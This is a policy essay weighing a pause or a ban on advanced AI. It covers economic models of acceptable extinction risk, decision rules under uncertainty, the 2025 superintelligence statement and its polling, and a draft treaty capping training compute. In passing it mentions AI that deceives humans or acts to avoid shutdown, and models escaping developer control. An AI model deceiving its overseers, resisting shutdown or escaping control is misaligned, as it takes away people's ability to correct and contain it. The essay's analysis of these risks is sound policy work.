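In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, which he measures in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. If g is the growth from another year of AI, δ the chance of extinction and v this ratio, another year is worthwhile as long as

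δ × v < g

With a 1% risk, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should switch the AI on. With a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so society should never switch it on.

If it does start, when should it stop? As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. With a 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can pass. The results differ enormously:

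| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's second model, society chooses once between adopting AI, which carries an immediate chance of extinction, and continuing with 2% growth. If AI brings 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 35% when γ is close to 1, but 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because wellbeing still has an upper limit.

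Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3. This is because, in the model, each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, while extra consumption is worth less and less. Giving more weight to the future makes society more cautious if AI only brings wealth. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because all the future generations would live longer too.

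Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and doesn't offer the results as a verdict on whether to shut AI down. He points out that the models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is far worse, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of formula for wellbeing, cautions that nobody has shown that γ describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Economists use γ to describe how an individual trades consumption in one year against another.

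The models' main gap, for a decision about pausing, is that they leave out safety progress over time. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has reduced the risk as far as it can. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, added safety progress during a pause and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found settings in which some pause is better than none. Another extension, *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, assumes as Jones does that society can decide about AI collectively, and calls this "a big if". Case (b) can't arise when there is only one decision-maker.

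### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to go ahead with AI, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die anyway unless medicine improves radically.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

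(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people die in the meantime who might have lived for centuries. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

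p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%. A society that starts at 20% should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. The table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
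|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

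These figures seem to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. People have an average of 40 years left, but most of them will not die in the next few. With 0.8% in the formula, the risk at which to launch drops from 19% to about 6%, and a society that starts at 20% should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. The wait should be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, a more realistic death rate makes the case for pausing considerably stronger under Bostrom's approach.

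The results also depend heavily on what people are assumed to value. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. If people also discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years, because the distant centuries that superintelligence might add then count for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is again best.

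In a later version of the model, Bostrom divides the wait into a period before the system is ready and a period between then and its wide deployment. He expects safety research to progress quickly at the start of the second period, when researchers can test the actual system instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, then much less. The best pause is about 16 months, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" because, if society could also choose how fast to develop the system, it should often have it ready sooner than it otherwise would, then pause before deploying it widely.

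He thinks some people have more to gain from an early launch than others. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose if it goes badly and less time to wait for it to become safer, so giving them priority would mean launching earlier. He also thinks a clumsy pause could do more harm than good, for instance if it exempted the military and so moved the most advanced work there. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead by pausing, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

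### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes three objections to Bostrom's argument. First, Bostrom leaves out future generations, although his own earlier work did much to make people care about them. Second, he counts how long and how well people would live but largely ignores what they want, and Haggstrom thinks most people would be appalled at risking an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Third, Bostrom never mentions consent, whereas Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody built superintelligence.

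Bostrom limits his conclusions to people alive today and says that these conclusions alone do not support any particular policy. In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse its moral stance all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. This answers the complaint about future generations, at least logically, but it doesn't address consent. His own comparison to surgery makes that omission more awkward, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is a good idea.

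How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whether future generations are included. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A few percent is far below 97%. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity should, which is worrying if the people who decide are a few executives and politicians thinking of their own lifespans.

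Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting until AI reaches human level to pause. Supporters of waiting expect human-level AI to help with safety research and think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then. Dickens accepts that an international pause would be hard to arrange now but thinks it would be even harder at human level. Anthropic's record gives this view some support, since the company dropped its promise to pause once keeping it began to look expensive. Waiting means rushing to the most dangerous point and then relying on people to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing.

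### What a year of delay buys

The case for a pause depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through a scenario with figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI in this scenario takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually everything, and the chance of losing control of it in that time is 75%. The group thinks a strict safety regime could cut this to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and computing power stays fixed.

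For the pause to have that effect, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. A year of it leaves about 36% of the danger. Gan adds up danger over time as a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed, H is 1.386, which gives a probability of 75%. The year of research reduces H to 0.493, and the danger from running existing models during the pause adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40%.

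The 40% is an assumption, so the scenario can't show that a pause would work that well. It is more useful for seeing what happens if the assumption is wrong. If research is only half as productive, the same equation gives a risk of about 57% after the pause. If research achieves nothing, the risk is about 76%, slightly higher than with no pause, because the existing models have had an extra year to go wrong. Pacing, too, helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of each step to a stronger model from the danger of each month spent running the current one. Slower development leaves the first unchanged and adds more months of the second.

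Gan also estimates what customers would lose. In one plan, developers spend a year putting all their computing power into safety research, then follow the original development path a year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so they need only an eighth of it to keep up the original pace, and the rest goes to safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if research is about 30% less productive than in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another plan can keep monthly danger under the same limit with seven and a half months of initial research and a loss of 4.1%. Neither loss estimate accounts for what rivals might do, except that Gan limits the delay to a year.

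### When people dispute the probabilities

The 75% is at the high end. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. People who disagree by that much may never agree on a value for p, and some think no meaningful value exists. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

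The best-known response is the precautionary principle, which in its usual form allows governments to act against a serious threat before scientists have established how likely it is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI's threat to humanity is scientifically unsettled in this way, so international law could in theory require precautionary regulation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price offers a simpler version: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

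This is a good reason to investigate AI's dangers, but it doesn't settle what to do about them. A pause can also have disastrous outcomes, such as a reckless rival taking the lead, so a principle that forbids every serious threat would forbid both pausing and going ahead. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a narrower version that avoids this problem by applying only to a choice between an option with well-understood consequences and one that could bring surprises nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation that covers only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. The well-understood option is the better choice if its advantage in the unforeseen cases, weighted by how seriously one takes them, exceeds the other's advantage in the foreseen ones. Building superintelligence clearly could bring surprises,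 but it is less certain that a worldwide pause counts as well understood, since nobody has ever tried one.

A stricter rule is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) thinks it is generally a terrible rule for regulators because it tends to reduce wellbeing. But he finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* adds that maximin is tempting when probabilities are unknown, as may be true of AI.

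Maximin doesn't favour a temporary pause, though people sometimes assume it does. In case (a), the worst outcome of going ahead is −100. The worst outcome of pausing first is −102, because the catastrophe can still happen afterwards and the pause itself subtracts 2. Never building AI scores 0. So maximin supports a permanent ban or, if a ban is impossible, going ahead immediately. Maximin doesn't account for a pause making catastrophe less likely, which is the purpose of a conditional pause.

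Another rule, minimax regret, suits the problem better. A choice's regret is how far its score falls short of the best available score, given how things turn out. The rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose people can't agree whether the pause in case (a) would work. If it works, pausing scores 86 and going ahead immediately scores 80, so going ahead has a regret of 6. If the pause achieves nothing, pausing scores 78 and going ahead scores 80, so pausing has a regret of 2. The rule therefore favors pausing, and nobody has to estimate how likely the pause is to work.

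But the answer depends on which possibilities people consider. If a rival might take the lead during the pause and raise the risk to 30%, pausing could leave the world with 40 instead of 80, and pausing now has the largest regret. So people who disagree about rivals will still disagree about the pause, even if they use the same rule.

### Keeping options open

A pause can be worthwhile even if it makes no AI system any safer, because it gives people time to find out which ones are dangerous. Take case (a) again, with a 10% chance that the next system would cause a catastrophe. Suppose that two years of testing would catch half of the dangerous systems without raising false alarms, and that developers would abandon any system that failed. The possible results are:

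- a 90% chance that the system is safe, worth 100;
- a 5% chance that it is dangerous and the tests miss it, worth −100;
- a 5% chance that it is dangerous and the tests catch it, worth 0.

That comes to 85, or 83 after subtracting 2 for the pause, compared with 80 for going ahead immediately. Economists call the difference option value. It exists because a developer who waits can still launch later, while a launch can be impossible to undo. If nobody would act on a bad test result, the option value disappears and the total falls to 78, because the 2 for testing is still subtracted.

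Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. This policy is close to a conditional pause, and it does better than any delay fixed in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years, because good results make it sensible to stop waiting, and the risk rises slightly.

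Waiting has option value only if people learn something while they wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up. Learning by doing is risky if nobody can scale the technology back down. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* still favours it, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause so that harms show up while people can still limit them. That seems right for many ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot. It is less convincing for a system that might escape its developers' control, because they may be unable to keep the experiment small.

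Koh and Sanguanmoo's own solution is a speed limit that a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They assume that the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and that it may know things the regulator doesn't. They prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the company privately learns. The company may go slower than the limit, which is good for everyone because it preserves the option of stopping. The regulator also never does better by abandoning the limit later. A limit of zero growth would be a pause, so the result supports pausing at some moments and moving at others. But they assume that there is only one company and that the regulator can enforce the limit on it.

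Rivalry reduces the option value of waiting, since somebody else may take the irreversible step while a developer waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries in which waiting makes AI safer, but leaves valuing the option to wait to later research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping early, despite the drawbacks, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities, so developers who plan to stop just short of them may overshoot.

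A pause might also be hard to undo. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. There will always be a little more to learn, so the option value of waiting could by itself justify waiting forever. Agreeing in advance on a condition for ending the pause makes this less likely.

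### Can anyone measure either side?

Some people object, with a good deal of evidence, that these calculations are useless because nobody can measure AI's risks or benefits. Serious estimates of the risk run from 5% to 75%. In Jones's first model with γ at 1, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator will greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe, which could hold up a useful technology for no reason.

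Continuing AI development is also a decision, and it depends on the same guesses about risks and benefits as pausing does. A company that trains its next model without estimating the risk still accepts that risk. If not knowing the risks and benefits were a reason not to act, it would count against training as much as against pausing.

Many decisions also need less precise estimates than the objection implies. In case (a), the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point, whether the risk starts at 10% or 40%, because the value of the pause depends on how much the risk changes. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree that a particular pause would be worthwhile. With the original numbers, someone who doubts that the pause would work should still support it if they think it has more than a one in four chance of working.

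The objection is strongest against estimates of how much safer a pause would make AI. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research averts, and his results depend heavily on that figure. Anyone who proposes a two-year halt should therefore explain what research would be done in that time and what results would show that the halt was worth continuing.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

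People who accept the arithmetic may still think it leaves out most of what a pause would sacrifice. Matthew Barnett, in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, notes that campaigners for a pause often describe themselves as friends of technology who make an exception only for AI. Barnett expects AI that can replace human labour to raise economic growth about tenfold and to drive nearly all innovation. If so, pausing that one technology would be like pausing electricity in 1880, since most other technologies came to depend on electricity.

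One commenter replied that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise well above 5% a year as companies adapted existing systems to robotics and other uses. Barnett was very sceptical, since most plans for a pause would restrict the supply of chips, which advanced robots also need for training. He is probably right that a pause would affect more than chatbots, although halting only the largest training runs would affect less than a general shortage of chips. Neither has much evidence about growth rates that no economy has ever had.

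Barnett's expectations give a rough idea of the losses from a two-year pause. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, delaying it by two years would leave the economy about 14% poorer at every later date than it would have been. On Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that permanent loss is about as bad as a 2.3% chance of extinction. About 124 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population, would also die during those two years. If AI would have saved all of them from the first day, the pause would have to reduce extinction risk by nearly four percentage points to outweigh these losses together. The pause in case (a) reduces it by exactly four, so on these assumptions it would be barely worthwhile.

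This is a serious objection to long pauses and to pauses with no clear purpose, but it doesn't rule out a short pause that makes AI substantially safer. The comparison with 1880 also leaves out the reason for pausing. Electricity killed people, but it had no realistic chance of killing everyone, so two years of research could not have removed four percentage points of extinction risk.

Barnett answers this too, with a comparison to farming, which destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers. They might have seen that as the end of everything that mattered, yet the world went on. Barnett argues that a future full of digital minds could likewise be valuable even if humans were no longer at its centre, or no longer existed. Barnett predicts peaceful coexistence and would regard violence by AI as a terrible tragedy, but does not accept that human extinction would end all value.

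Anyone who agrees should give catastrophe a better score than −100. Suppose they give it 0, the same as never building AI. In case (a), going ahead is then worth 90 and pausing first is worth 92, so pausing is still better. Going ahead is at least as good only if a world in which AI has wiped out humanity is worth at least 50, half as much as one in which everything goes well.

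## How a conditional pause differs from a ban on superintelligence

Never building AI scored 0 in the calculations above because it gives up all the benefits as well as the risks. But the best-known campaign against superintelligence calls for a ban that could be lifted, which has a lot in common with a conditional pause. The two policies still differ when nobody knows whether the next AI system is dangerous, because the ban would block it and the conditional pause would allow it.

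### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a 30-word statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The quotation is from the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

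The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the Pope's AI adviser, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 names at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000. The idea reached Congress in September 2026 as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

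Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since countries routinely forbid the sale of a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe, and people don't usually call that a ban on medicine. But the prohibition would begin at once, so it is a moratorium with a condition for ending it.

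The statement is vague about what it would stop today. Its preamble, which Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company could truthfully describe each new model as only slightly stronger than the last, and reach superintelligence without ever starting a project to build it. Anyone enforcing the ban therefore has to decide which work to stop while AI is still well short of superintelligence.

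### What the poll asked

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that included the "enormous benefits" its supporters expect, the "extreme risks" its critics fear, and many researchers' view that such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

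When asked how developers should proceed with superhuman AI, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% would allow it only after it had been confirmed safe and controllable. About 16% were content with normal commercial development or wanted it as quickly as possible, and the rest were in between or unsure.

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the first two groups. They agree about what should happen now, but nearly half of the people in them chose a permanent ban and so don't support the statement's exit conditions. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He calculated this by subtracting the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, which counts everyone who was unsure or happy with ordinary commercial development as an opponent of racing.

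Some people who support a pause also support slow development. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at the same time.

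Among people who did well on a quiz about current AI, 72% opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who did badly. This gap may not show that knowledge makes people more cautious, because the quiz favored anyone who had followed the arguments about AI risk. It marked people correct for answering that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down.

A later poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026), offered a different choice and found that likely voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. It surveyed 1,007 people, and most of its questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans want proof of safety before companies build much stronger AI, but weak evidence about whether they would rather get it through a ban or through rules that let development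 continue in the meantime.

### A treaty to carry out the ban

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have described how the prohibition might work in practice. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a draft treaty of 15 articles. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the newer draft gives much more detail on how compliance would be checked.

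Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that promise not to develop superintelligence or materially advance towards it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the halt to cover the whole world.

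The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, developers could train whatever they liked.

Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations. The coalition could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing chatbots.

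These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. PauseAI's threshold is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. So they chose a limit on computing power below the level at which they expect danger, leaving some room for training methods to improve.

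Methods improve quickly. On the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would therefore take

10^24 / 3^t

after t years. That falls to 10^22, below which nobody would be checking, in a little over four years. A single breakthrough could shorten this, since one invention, the transformer design behind modern chatbots, is thought to have cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. So the treaty would also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods and better AI chips.

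Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and move it to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more than that. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone could cheat with a small undeclared cluster, but only slowly. At the declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly.

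If a country cheated, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI hardware. Yudkowsky called for something similar in 2023, but with less procedure.

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues expect it to delay superintelligence for "potentially decades", until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and agree that their methods work. They also suggest that leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the limits. But none of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, so either could keep them in place for as long as it stayed in the treaty. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

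Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign anything like this. They present it as a goal to work towards, starting with modest steps such as sharing information about large training runs.

### Five points of comparison

The table sets a conditional pause beside the six-month halt that the 2023 letter requested, the October 2025 statement and the draft treaty.

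| | Conditional pause | Six-month halt (2023) | Statement (2025) | Draft treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers may do by default** | Continue all work | Use existing models and train models no stronger than GPT-4 | Anything short of developing superintelligence | Use existing models, train small ones and build approved specialised AI |
| **What starts the halt** | A trigger, such as a bad test result | Agreement to the letter | The start of the prohibition | The treaty's entry into force |
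| **Who bears the burden of proof** | Those who want to stop, until the trigger; then developers | Developers during the halt; those who want to stop once it runs out | Developers | Developers, who must satisfy both the US and China |
| **What it covers** | Whatever work the rule names | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that would make the limit useless |
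| **What ends it** | Meeting the exit condition | The end of six months, unless somebody extends it | Scientific consensus and public support | A decision by both the US and China |

A ban "until proven safe" is therefore conditional too. Once triggered, a conditional pause can look the same as the statement's prohibition, with the same kind of exit condition and the same burden on developers. Scher and colleagues even accept techno-prudentialism's central comparison, between risks and benefits. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and they want world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths.

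A conditional pause and a ban with an exit condition differ only in how they treat systems that nobody can classify as safe or dangerous. The pause allows developers to build these systems by default, while the ban prohibits them. If tests could classify every planned system, both policies would allow exactly the same ones.

Most systems could turn out to be neither provably dangerous nor provably safe. By 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its biology tests to show that its models were either. A rule that required proof of danger would have let the company continue, while one that required proof of safety would have made it stop. The draft treaty goes a long way toward requiring proof of safety. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without permission, the coalition must assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence.

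The default also determines what happens when governments can't agree. If the US government thinks a new kind of model is safe and the Chinese government doesn't, the halt continues under the treaty, but development would continue under a conditional pause that both governments had to trigger. The choice of default therefore matters a great deal if governments are likely to be slow and divided.

A law or treaty can combine both kinds of rule. The draft treaty contains a small conditional pause, since its technical body could halt a medium-sized training run that showed worrying abilities and let it resume once the danger had passed. A government could likewise forbid training above a very high limit and apply a conditional pause to everything below it.

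### If the warning comes too late

Supporters of a ban have a strong argument that a conditional pause could come too late. Developers learn what a model can do mostly by training and then testing it, so a pause triggered by test results can begin only after the model exists. That is soon enough if the model is only somewhat dangerous. But if it can already cause a catastrophe, someone may have stolen it, or it may be escaping its developer's control, by the time anyone reads the results.

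A late halt is also harder to enforce. As long as existing models are fairly harmless, inspectors need only find out whether somebody is training a new one. Once a model is dangerous to run, they also have to watch what people do with it, which is much more intrusive. A model that can do AI research may find training methods that need fewer chips, which would weaken any limit on computing power. Delay also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments more time to build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues conclude that the halt has to come before anyone builds the models that would justify it.

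Defenders of a conditional pause can set the trigger early, as Anthropic did with the safety buffer in its original policy. But a buffer works only if abilities grow roughly in step with something developers can measure, and a new training method could produce a jump in abilities larger than the buffer. Setting the trigger earlier also brings the conditional pause closer to a ban, because eventually even an ordinary next model would set it off.

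Some invented numbers show how much depends on the warning. As before, success is worth +100, a catastrophe −100, and each year of delay costs 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI would cause a catastrophe, and that a ten-year halt would make it safe. A ban that starts now is worth 90. Under a conditional pause, the same halt happens only if the trigger reveals a danger. If the trigger misses a share m of dangerous systems, the conditional pause is worth

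0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (1 − m) × 90 − 0.1 × m × 100 = 99 − 19m

so the ban is better if the trigger misses more than about 47% of them. If the halt has to last 20 years, the ban is worth only 80, and even a trigger that never worked would do just as well.

That seems to count heavily against a treaty that could last for decades, but people who count future generations would score extinction far below −100. If extinction scores −1,000, the 20-year ban is better when the trigger misses more than one in six dangerous systems. A person who thinks superintelligence would probably turn out fine can therefore still support a long ban if they think that extinction is much worse than delay and that the tests are not very good.

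### What a ban gives up

The first argument against the ban is that its grounds are uncertain. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed humans at everything. That is alarming, but most of them thought the chance was lower. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without bans on more advanced versions.

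Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the 10%, but it does little to persuade people who think the figure is a guess. Regulators also usually know more about how a reactor might fail than anyone knows about superintelligence.

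The losses from the ban would be fairly certain. Scher and colleagues list several themselves: useful abilities that nobody would develop, costs to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead in AI. Supporters of the ban often say that specialised tools could provide most of the benefits. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, said there was "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most out of AI. That may be right for predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is less convincing for work that draws on many fields at once. The draft treaty would also hold back general-purpose models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

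The losses would also keep growing if nobody ever lifted the ban, which is a real possibility because scientists would have to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. A conditional pause avoids these losses until its trigger is met. But it depends on a useful warning, which seems more likely for dangers that grow gradually, such as help with hacking, than for a sudden loss of control.

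### Would it take a surveillance state?

In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin reports that he would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would use the time to make them more secure and help fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked those for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

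Max Hodak, on the same panel, replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". In 2023, Belrose had made a similar objection to a global pause. The objection deserves a serious answer because a halt would mostly stop honest developers unless governments enforced it, and enforcing it by watching everyone might be worse than many of the harms it prevents.

Hodak's description doesn't fit Hendrycks's proposal very well. The biggest training runs take place in enormous data centres. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size from their buildings and power use. Governments already monitor other industries closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat companies can't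 slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

The draft treaty would go much further. Its limit is 16 chips, and even clusters of just under 100 could be hard to find. Governments would have to monitor chip sales and factories, and might have to question distributors and data-centre technicians. Most people would notice little of this, because nobody would inspect phones, laptops or games consoles.

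For AI researchers, the term "surveillance state" would be only a slight exaggeration. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors inside some organisations. Countries would punish prohibited research and forbid people to publish or teach it.

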